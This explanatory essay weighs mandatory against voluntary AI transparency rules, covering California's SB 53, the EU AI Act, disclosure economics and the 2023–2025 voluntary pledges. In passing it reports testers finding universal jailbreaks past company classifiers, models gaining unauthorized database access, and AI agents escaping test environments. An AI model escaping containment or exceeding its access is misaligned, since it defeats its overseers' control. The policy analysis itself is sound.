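# Mandatory and voluntary AI transparency rules: their trade-offs and the risk of outdated requirements

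## What AI transparency rules ask for and who receives the information

AI transparency rules are the laws, codes and public promises that set out what companies disclose about the AI systems they build, and to whom. Most recent rules concern frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some laws define this group by annual revenue, some by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and some by both.

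By December 2026, binding rules of this kind applied in the European Union and California. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. South Korea also has a framework act, but its requirements concern "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws as well. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers have until January 1, 2027 to register in New York, and the Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on their largest training runs, but President Trump rescinded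 it in January 2025.

### What a frontier developer knows

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this information never leaves the company, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, explains. The report accepts that companies have legitimate reasons for withholding information, such as intellectual property and security, but notes that doing so can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed data. Outsiders cannot get this information by building their own copy of the model, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

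Once a company releases a model, anyone can probe it, and the company usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Leading companies also use unreleased systems that are more capable than anything available to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how much this internal use can differ from that of a public chatbot. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and a company may let an internal system read its private code or launch training runs. Internal use doesn't generate the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from rivals that a public product does, so a regulator cannot reliably find out which systems exist or what they do.

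The most consequential internal use is probably AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop new ones. In its extreme form, called recursive self-improvement, AI takes over that work entirely and each generation builds a better one. Kwon and Casper cite a voluntary public statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code.

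The last two kinds of information that transparency rules ask for are incidents and plans. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) noted in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection with more than 2,000 reports at the time, covered tangible harms from deployed systems but left out near misses. The database would not show that a model almost did damage inside a company, nor would it include the company's next training run or its planned uses for the resulting model.

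*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and colleagues, 2025) roughly measures how much major developers tell the public. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tended to publish their test results but say much less about their methods, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Because the index measures public disclosure, a company that told a government everything and the public nothing would score low.

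### Four choices that people confuse

People arguing about transparency often use "mandatory" as if it also meant public, detailed and verified. Rule writers have to decide each of these separately.

Under mandatory disclosure, a law such as SB 53 requires a company to give information to the public or a government body and sets a penalty for failing to do so. A voluntary commitment is a public promise to disclose something, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers signed at the Seoul summit in 2024. Breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own. Companies also share a good deal of information informally, without a fixed duty to do so, through blog posts, briefings for officials, and conversations between their staff and outside evaluators.

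**Public or confidential.** The EU AI Act requires a public summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model, while SB 53 requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Kolt and colleagues would give details of training runs and planned applications only to governments. Risk assessments, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contribute reports themselves. They concede that the categories overlap, since a technique for making a model behave well can be both a safeguard and a capability. Several of Kolt's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the scheme keeps commercially sensitive material from competitors. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) lean towards public disclosure, arguing that citizens, journalists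 and academics are often the first to notice harms. A common compromise is to publish documents with passages redacted for security or to protect trade secrets.

**Fixed content or content the company chooses.** California's AB 2013, a 2024 law, sets the subject of disclosure by requiring developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. SB 53 requires a safety framework describing how a company assesses and manages severe risks, but leaves most of the content to the company. Companies have similar freedom when they report on internal use of their models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of internal use and that the EU's code of practice calls for a description of how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", yet neither text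 specifies what the company should reveal. Two companies could therefore both comply with summaries that officials could not compare. The paper proposes questions to fill this gap, including how long models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

Specifying exactly what companies must disclose has drawbacks. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce than broad principles, but that they go out of date faster and encourage box-ticking.

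Outsiders check only some of the information that companies provide. Anthropic and OpenAI gave testers at the British and American government AI institutes access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. The testers found ways past them, including "universal jailbreaks" that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independently verifying the internal-use summaries under SB 53; the state receives the company's summary without the underlying test data. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

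The classifier tests came from cooperation between companies and government institutes, while the law requires the unchecked summaries. Whether a disclosure is legally required is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it is. Legislators have noticed this problem. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries now want mandatory audits by outside evaluators, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

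### Who can change a rule, and how quickly

A disclosure requirement can appear in a statute, an agency rule, a code of practice, a technical standard or a company's own policy. With one exception, these are listed roughly from hardest to easiest to change.

Only a legislature can amend a statute, and Bengio and colleagues write that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. California moved fast by that standard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill, in September 2024. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

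A legislature can also let an agency set or change the details of a law without passing a new one, which is called delegated rulemaking. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments and adopts a final text, which commonly takes from several months to a couple of years. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general this power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), the final version dropped it, and the state's Department of Technology makes recommendations to the Legislature instead. If a definition becomes outdated, the department can recommend a change but must wait for lawmakers to make it. The loss of rulemaking power therefore makes it harder to close the gap between what a law requires companies to report and what current knowledge suggests is worth reporting, which is called statutory lag.

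Codes of practice spell out how a company can meet a general duty in a statute. The European Commission published the EU's code for general-purpose models in July 2025, about eleven months after the AI Act entered into force and three weeks before the duties applied. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that EU legislators chose a code because formal standard-setting was too slow for the Act's timetable. The faster process was less independent, since industry heavily influenced the text, and the code leaves companies considerable discretion over how they comply. Revising it would require another round of drafting and consultation, which would presumably take months.

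Technical standards are the exception because they have less legal force than a statute or an agency rule but can take as long to produce. Committees write them, and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, allows three years for a new standard by default and two on its accelerated track. At the approval stages, two thirds of the participating members must vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. The European "harmonised standards" for the AI Act have also been slow. They are optional, but a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply, which *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) calls fundamental to putting the Act into practice. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC agreed to write them in May 2023. The set was still incomplete when *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) appeared in January 2026, and *Regulating AI Agents*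 names the delay as a key factor in the postponement of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. A legislature that leaves the details to a standards body to keep its rules current may therefore face long delays.

A company can rewrite its own policy whenever its management agrees. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. SB 53 holds companies to the commitments in these frameworks, even though the companies write them themselves. This keeps the text easy to update, but it also gives companies some reason to promise less.

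Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles in law, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies apply them, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. They base this advice on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably want more rules from the start. The advice also depends on the monitoring, because without it companies would judge their own compliance.

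### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

Governments also have to decide when to write rules. Newsom requested the California Report in the month he vetoed SB 1047, and Bommasani and colleagues published it in June 2025. The report calls this timing problem the "evidence dilemma", a term it takes from an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if it waits for better evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could catch society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

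In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues restate the dilemma with one significant change. They write that acting too early risks "entrenching ineffective policies". If a useless reporting requirement stays in a statute for ten years, it keeps taking up the attention of people who should be looking at something else. The California Report had already warned that early design choices tend to persist, and had advised legislators to build in ways of updating thresholds, including replacing the metric altogether. The case against waiting has also grown stronger. Singer and colleagues point out that models have since found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases, risks that had been hypothetical.

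Both reports propose to ease the dilemma with rules meant primarily to produce evidence. A government that does not yet know what safety measures to require can still require companies to report what they test, what they find and what goes wrong, then use this information to write better rules. Under this approach, called "trust but verify", the companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies or other outsiders check their claims.

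The case for verifying what companies disclose rests largely on history. The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, notes that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Tobacco companies funded research bodies whose calls for further study kept up an appearance of scientific doubt. The report expressly does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. It argues only that an industry can hold the best evidence about its own product and still mislead everyone else about it, so disclosure without verification is not enough.

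The two reports are not independent support for the idea, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the first, contributed to the second before moving to Anthropic. The argument also has a weakness, since a legislature that wants evidence still has to decide early which evidence to collect, and a list of required disclosures can go out of date like any other rule. The verification half also remains less developed. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

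## The arguments for legal duties and for informal channels

A standard argument in economics is that governments rarely need to force sellers to disclose what they know. If buyers realise that a seller is withholding something, they assume the worst, so every seller except the worst does better by disclosing. Frontier AI meets few of the conditions this argument requires. The unmet conditions are much of the case for legal duties, but also part of the case against them, because some would remain unmet even after a law is passed.

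### Why companies might disclose without a law

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the box must be empty. Grossman deliberately chose a hard case, a monopolist who will never meet these buyers again, and even this seller ends up telling the whole truth. Paul Milgrom gave a game-theoretic version at about the same time. Economists call this unravelling, because each disclosure makes buyers more suspicious of what the seller still leaves unsaid.

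In a simple example, customers would value the safety practices of five AI companies at 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 if they knew about them. Customers value any silent company at the average of the silent group. When all five are silent, that average is 60, so the companies at 100 and 80 gain by disclosing. The average of the other three is then 40, so the company at 60 discloses as well. The average of the remaining two is 30, so the company at 40 also discloses. Customers can then work out that the last company is worth 20.

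Disclosure usually has a cost, for example because it takes staff time, requires outside validation or reveals secrets to competitors. If it costs 15, the company at 60 still discloses, because it keeps 45 rather than the 40 it would get in the silent group. The company at 40 would keep only 25, so it prefers to stay silent and be treated as a 30. If disclosure costs 25, the company at 60 would keep only 35, so it stays silent too. The table shows what each company ends up with.

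| Quality | No cost | Cost of 15 | Cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 85 | 75 |
| 80 | 80 | 65 | 55 |
| 60 | 60 | 45 | 40 (silent) |
| 40 | 40 | 30 (silent) | 40 (silent) |
| 20 | 20 | 30 (silent) | 40 (silent) |

Customers are right on average in all three columns. With a cost of 25, for example, the silent companies are worth 120 in total and customers value them at 120. Being right on average may be enough for someone buying apples, but not if a single careless company could cause a catastrophe, because customers value the company at 20 as if it were at 40. That company also has little reason to improve, since it would have to raise its quality above 65 before disclosing paid better than silence, as long as customers' view of the silent group stayed the same.

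A law could make the last three companies disclose, at a further cost of 75. The extra disclosure is worthwhile only if someone uses the information to choose differently or to make the companies behave differently. Milgrom (2009), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, asks whether sellers will test and report too little or too much when both are costly.

Grossman thought that where disclosure is free, a law requiring it does harm. American securities law requires the issuer of a new stock to disclose every material fact. When something goes wrong, buyers can sue over an omitted fact, so issuers protect themselves by disclosing so much that buyers struggle to find the parts that matter. But Grossman acknowledged that his theorem fails once disclosure is costly, and he asked readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution".

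### Where the argument breaks down for AI

Outsiders often cannot check what an AI company says about safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI as "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, but writes in a personal capacity. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, similarly criticises companies that rate a model's risk as "low" or "medium" without showing how they tested it. Even an honest test can be wrong, and CDT cites an independent run of OpenAI's o3-mini model on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, that produced substantially different results from OpenAI's own. Claims about training data are even harder to check. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu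 and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so nobody can establish from the finished model alone that a developer left out a particular book.

In Grossman's example, buyers also know that the seller has counted the apples. Outsiders often do not know whether an AI company has run a given test, so its silence could mean a bad result or no result. A company can exploit this by not running the test. Grossman acknowledged that a disclosure law appears to have benefits when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", and gave the many possible defects of a house as his example. Outsiders are in much the same position with a frontier developer's unreleased systems.

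People don't always draw the right conclusion when they know that someone is withholding information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which senders could reveal or withhold what they knew. The senders revealed good news, withheld bad news and predicted the receivers' behaviour fairly accurately. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers of everyday goods such as apples get this feedback with each purchase, but nobody can learn about catastrophic risk by living through repeated catastrophes.

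Customers may not reward safety either. Someone who wants a coding assistant gets almost no personal benefit from the developer's precautions against a catastrophe, since the harm would fall on everyone. Some business customers are an exception because, as CDT notes, their interests and legal obligations can require them to care how risky a model is. But they need a safer product to switch to, and there may not be one if all developers do the same thing. Shen and colleagues suspect that all developers train on copyrighted text, for example.

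The last difficulty is that competitors also learn from safety warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders learned that they needed to start patching, and rivals learned that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem. A laboratory with hard evidence of a danger decides whether to publish a warning. If it does, defenders reduce the risk, while a rival decides whether to bring forward its next research push. Advanced laboratories produce dangerous findings more often, so the rival takes a warning as a hint that it may be behind. Advanced laboratories also lose more if the rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence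 of a hazard publish it, against 28% of the others. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for real companies, but they suggest that voluntary warnings could be scarcest where AI is most advanced. In Grossman's market, by contrast, the sellers with the best products disclose first.

### The case for legal duties

A law can require disclosure from companies that would otherwise stay silent, which in the five-company example are the ones with the worst practices. It can also remain in force after the managers who first chose to be open have left. CDT expects companies to be more tempted to break voluntary commitments as models improve, because delaying a release to meet a disclosure promise costs more when the model would earn more, and because dangerous capabilities are embarrassing to report.

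Anthropic made a similar point in July 2025, when *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed legally requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that they comply with it, and release a system card with each new model. Its example thresholds were annual revenue of around $100 million, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Several leading companies already published such documents, and Anthropic argued that a law would stop them from withdrawing the documents as models became more powerful. Anthropic had an interest in such a law, which would hold its competitors to practices it had already adopted. It later endorsed SB 53, praising the bill for letting developers choose how they implement safety measures.

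Whether a reluctant company complies with a law depends on the penalty for breaking it. Shen and colleagues use AB 2013, California's training-data law, as a cautionary example. The law does not assign enforcement to a particular agency, so the state would probably have to rely on its Unfair Competition Law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A frank description of the training data could expose a developer to much larger copyright or privacy claims, so the developer might rationally decide to break the disclosure law. The EU AI Act is less prone to this problem because its fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

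Mandates can also make companies comparable. CDT observes that developers use different methods to test for the same danger, so researchers cannot compare the results. But a legal duty only helps if it includes a common format. AB 2013 has none, and Shen and colleagues recall that one critic called California's similarly unstandardised privacy disclosures "functionally useless". The European Commission issued a template for its training-data summaries. Safety tests are harder to standardise. Anthropic warned in its 2025 proposal that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods become outdated within months. A law could perhaps specify how companies describe a test, including the model version and methods used, but let them choose the test.

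A mandate should also remove the competitive penalty for candour. A company that voluntarily publishes bad news looks worse than a rival that found the same problem and kept quiet. If both have to publish, neither is put at a disadvantage. This seems right where the penalty is embarrassment, but Ding's model shows that it can fail where the penalty is a faster race. In the numerical example, 70% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival wants to speed up if it thinks a warning has more than a 60% chance of having come from one. When warnings are voluntary, enough advanced laboratories keep quiet to hold that chance at exactly 60%. The rival then has no preference either way, and it speeds up after about three warnings in five. If every laboratory had to publish, the chance would be 70% and the rival would speed up every time. This would add four percentage points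 to the probability of an accident, while the defenders' precautions would remove only three.

The result depends on the numbers Ding chose and on the rival still being able to catch up. If the leader were too far ahead to catch, a warning would discourage the rival instead. The result also concerns warnings about dangerous capabilities, and rivals would presumably learn much less from a published safety framework. Even so, it is a good reason to keep some compulsory warnings confidential. Requiring companies to report only to a government body would produce warnings from those that would otherwise stay silent, without alerting their rivals, as long as the reports do not leak and enough defenders hear about the danger.

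Finally, a law can penalize false statements. Anthropic's proposal would make it illegal for a company to lie about whether it complies with its own framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who reported the lie. Voluntary standards already have some legal force, however. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. A developer that ignored a well-known voluntary safety standard might lose on similar grounds. But a negligence suit comes after the harm, and damages are little use after a disaster that no company could pay for. A ban on false statements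 could apply earlier, but only to statements precise enough to be false, which gives companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes the main case on behalf of startups against mandates. In *AI Model Facts*, he argues that penalties for inaccurate or incomplete disclosures force companies to spend heavily on avoiding mistakes. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers to do this, while a startup may not have a general counsel and could face different requirements in every state. This is a serious objection to laws that cover developers of all sizes, but a much weaker one to rules like those Anthropic proposed, which exempt small companies. Compliance costs may also fall. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026) expects AI to take over much of the routine compliance work, and has suggested laws that take effect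 only once a cheap automated system can do it.

Perault would require only a short fact sheet listing a model's release date, training data cutoff and supported languages, the company's location, links to its terms, and perhaps some standard benchmark scores. Nearly any developer could produce one, but it would reveal almost nothing about what frontier developers know about their own risks.

His constitutional objection is harder to avoid. American courts generally accept compulsory commercial disclosures if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement is not unduly burdensome. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against two state laws, one that made online businesses assess risks to children and one that made social media companies report on their content moderation. In the first case, it held that the First Amendment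 also limits disclosures that only the government sees. Perault concludes that courts would strike down many requirements to predict future AI risks. CDT, which supports transparency rules, also advised California to take the First Amendment into account. A law that requires a company to report what it tested and what happened is probably easier to defend in court than one that requires it to predict what might happen, although forecasts are a large part of what governments want to know about catastrophic risk.

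### The case for informal channels

Informal channels let a company publish a finding or call an official the same day its researchers understand it. Formal reports are often tied to events the rule writers foresaw, such as a new model's release. CDT notes that developers increasingly make small, frequent updates instead, none big enough to warrant a system card, although together they can change a model's risks considerably. A company can describe such changes in a blog post immediately, but it decides whether to write one. After a series of AI agents escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate.

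LawAI's essay *Radical Optionality* nevertheless advises governments to avoid overregulation for now, while quickly building the information channels and legal authorities they may need later. It argues that nobody knows what advanced AI will be able to do, and that a competent government body takes years to build. On this view, a reporting duty is worth having early because it leaves the government free to choose other rules, or none.

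Private conversations can also be more detailed and candid than public documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how outside evaluators working inside a company might report their findings. Under the most secretive arrangement, the public would not even learn that an assessment took place. This protects trade secrets and security, and may make developers more willing to let evaluators in. Under a less secretive arrangement, the developer has a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep control of the text.

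Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to disclose how a company governs its internal models could discourage it from examining its own practices closely, because it might have to publish unfavourable findings. A duty to carry out specified tests would partly address this, but it would not make the company look for problems those tests don't cover.

Ding's model supports having a confidential channel as well as a public one. When advanced laboratories can also report privately to defenders, the share that report at all rises from 18% to 31%. The rival has less reason to react to the remaining public warnings, and speeds up after 8% of them instead of 61%. Accident risk falls by more than six times as much, although this result assumes that nothing leaks.

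Cotra argues for publishing the evidence anyway. She thinks the debate about verifying companies' claims has started in the wrong place, because the claims are too vague to verify and no company's claims cover all the important questions. She says we need far more concrete evidence about the risk and about what companies are doing to manage it. She thinks companies should produce much of this evidence, and outside investigators should produce more by forming and testing hypotheses, as other scientists do. She wants the investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that readers have to trust only their honesty, not their judgement.

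She sees three benefits in publication. First, safety researchers at one company could learn what another does in enough detail to try it themselves. They already read competitors' system cards and risk reports for this purpose, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Private exchanges between laboratories could work in theory, but she reports that people have tried them and found them very hard. Second, publication lets scientists from outside the industry take part, and they would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from moving fast. Third, it allows people to judge the evaluators. If an evaluator gives only a one-line verdict after visiting a company, nobody can tell whether the investigation was any good, and companies can get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

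Cotra's third point is a strong answer to the case for confidential assessments, since secrecy may increase access but make it impossible to tell what the access achieved. Her argument and Ding's conflict less than they appear to, because Cotra mostly wants evidence about safety practices, whereas the rival in Ding's argument reacts to signs of progress in capabilities. Charnock and colleagues point out that describing how a company trains a model to behave well generally reveals no specific weakness, but describing its monitoring system or classifiers might help someone get around them. Much safety evidence could therefore be public, but some would have to stay private. Cotra concedes that METR published its methods but not its prompts or code when it investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents.

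Her essay leaves open whether the law should compel publication. She eventually wants enforceable industry-wide standards, but argues that nobody can write them properly without better evidence. Her position is close to the "trust but verify" approach, though she would put less weight on checking what companies now say and more on gathering new evidence.

The remaining advantage of informal channels is that a company can change what it measures. If researchers discover that a test is misleading, a company that reports it voluntarily can drop it without waiting for anyone to amend a rule. But a company can also drop a test because the results have become embarrassing, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason was the real one. One answer is to let somebody else revise the requirements. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that a government agency review at least once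 a year which developers the rules cover, and perhaps update the detailed guidance through rulemaking. It also suggests a standard for risk reports that names no particular metric. Under this standard, someone who reads the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. Such a requirement would go out of date slowly, though only an evaluator who had seen the unpublished information could say whether a company had met it.

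### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Much of the case for transparency assumes that it improves how companies behave as well as what others know about them. CDT argues that a developer will be more reluctant to skip a safety test if it has to admit it publicly. Anthropic has claimed that transparency can draw companies into "positive-sum competitions", and Perault expects some companies to compete over the quality of their disclosures without any legal duty. These mechanisms are plausible, but CDT, Anthropic and Perault offer no measurements of their effect on AI developers.

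Mandated disclosure has a discouraging record in other industries. Its best-known critics are the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. According to Shen and colleagues' summary of their work, most people find the large amount of required information neither comprehensible nor useful. Borrowers taking out an American federal home loan face 50 different disclosure forms, which have not curbed predatory lending. Hardly anyone can absorb the privacy policies of the services they use.

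Shen and colleagues build on this critique and identify three fallacies behind laws on AI training data: that the required information serves the law's purpose, that companies will supply it accurately, and that supplying it will change behaviour. AB 2013 illustrates the first. It requires developers to say whether their data includes copyrighted work, but an author who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book would need to be able to search the data.

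They illustrate the second mistake with American food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products in its random samples misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Food is also much easier to test than a training dataset. The rules on labelling sesame, an allergen, illustrate the third mistake. Producers listed sesame as an ingredient more often because they were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting it than for leaving it out. AI developers could similarly list thousands of data sources without indicating which ones matter.

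This evidence counts heavily against the hope that ordinary customers will read safety disclosures and punish careless companies, but less against disclosure to experts. A safety framework can work if a few dozen competent people read it and some of them can put pressure on the company. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosure rules to serve intermediaries such as journalists, academics and non-profits, who can explain the contents to everyone else. They also want a common format and a clearly responsible agency with enough money to enforce the rules. Their paper is about training data, so applying it to safety testing is partly an analogy, but the enforcement problem is probably similar because most government agencies have little AI expertise.

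Expert readers are not enough if the company treats the documents as a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued. CDT worries about similar "transparency-washing" in AI, where token disclosures place no burden on developers and use up the political will for better rules.

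Anthropic's position has moved in this direction. In 2025 it presented public frameworks and system cards as a practical first step. By June 2026 it considered transparency alone "not sufficient" and self-assessment "not enough". It wanted developers to engage independent evaluators who would publish reviews of their risk reports. It also wanted an agency that could seek penalties when companies failed to test or report, and it set out options for blocking the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

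## Voluntary pledges by AI companies, 2023 to 2025

Before California and the European Union had binding rules, developers made most of their public disclosures about the risks of frontier models under two sets of voluntary pledges. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first set to the White House in July 2023. Sixteen companies made the second at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The following years were the first large test of whether companies would keep disclosing risks when no law required it.

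### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to "red-team" their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour) and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who reported flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to research societal risks and to support AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

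Under the remaining commitment, number six, companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

The text set no deadline, so a company could publish its report months after the model and still claim to have kept its pledge. It didn't define "significant" or set a level of detail for reports. The Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

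The scope was also ambiguous. The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, the promise would soon cover almost every important new model. If the frontier moved with each release, companies had promised reports only for models more powerful than every other model on the market.

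Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. This made sense for companies behind the frontier, since the July wording might have committed them to nothing. But it also meant a company could release a model slightly weaker than its best without a report. The new text also softened the red-teaming promise by adding that companies would attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

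The White House called the pledges a first step towards binding obligations. They were to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House did not say whether a state law would count, so it is unclear whether SB 53 ended the pledges for the companies it covers.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had still not provided this access by late April 2024, before the Seoul summit.

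The signatories in Seoul included several companies from outside the United States, such as Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu, as well as Elon Musk's xAI. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on May 21, and more organisations had joined by February 2025. The central promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company would define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below that point. If a company could not reduce the risk enough, it would not develop or deploy the model.

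Companies set these thresholds themselves. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company could judge for itself when the exception applied. The signatories did not promise a report for every model, and the text set no deadline for test results. As in the July 2023 text, the frontier was defined by comparison with other models. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, describes frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

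The promise to publish a framework had a deadline, which seems to have made it more effective. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit began. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, around the deadline, and xAI published a draft. Several other signatories missed the deadline. Still, three large companies published the same kind of document in the month it was due, which is better evidence that a pledge changed behaviour than any available for the White House reports.

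### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

In spring 2025, two releases exposed gaps in the pledges' wording. On March 25, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google published a model card, its name for a system card, on April 16. It told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it had planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. The card was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of CDT called the documentation "meager".

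In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including checks by the British institute.

Google can argue that it kept to the wording of both pledges, because neither said when a report was due and it did eventually publish one. Its "experimental" label is a weaker defence, because the White House commitment applied to public releases, and a model that anyone can open in a browser has been publicly released. A report is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a new model, and for three weeks they had to make that decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro without one.

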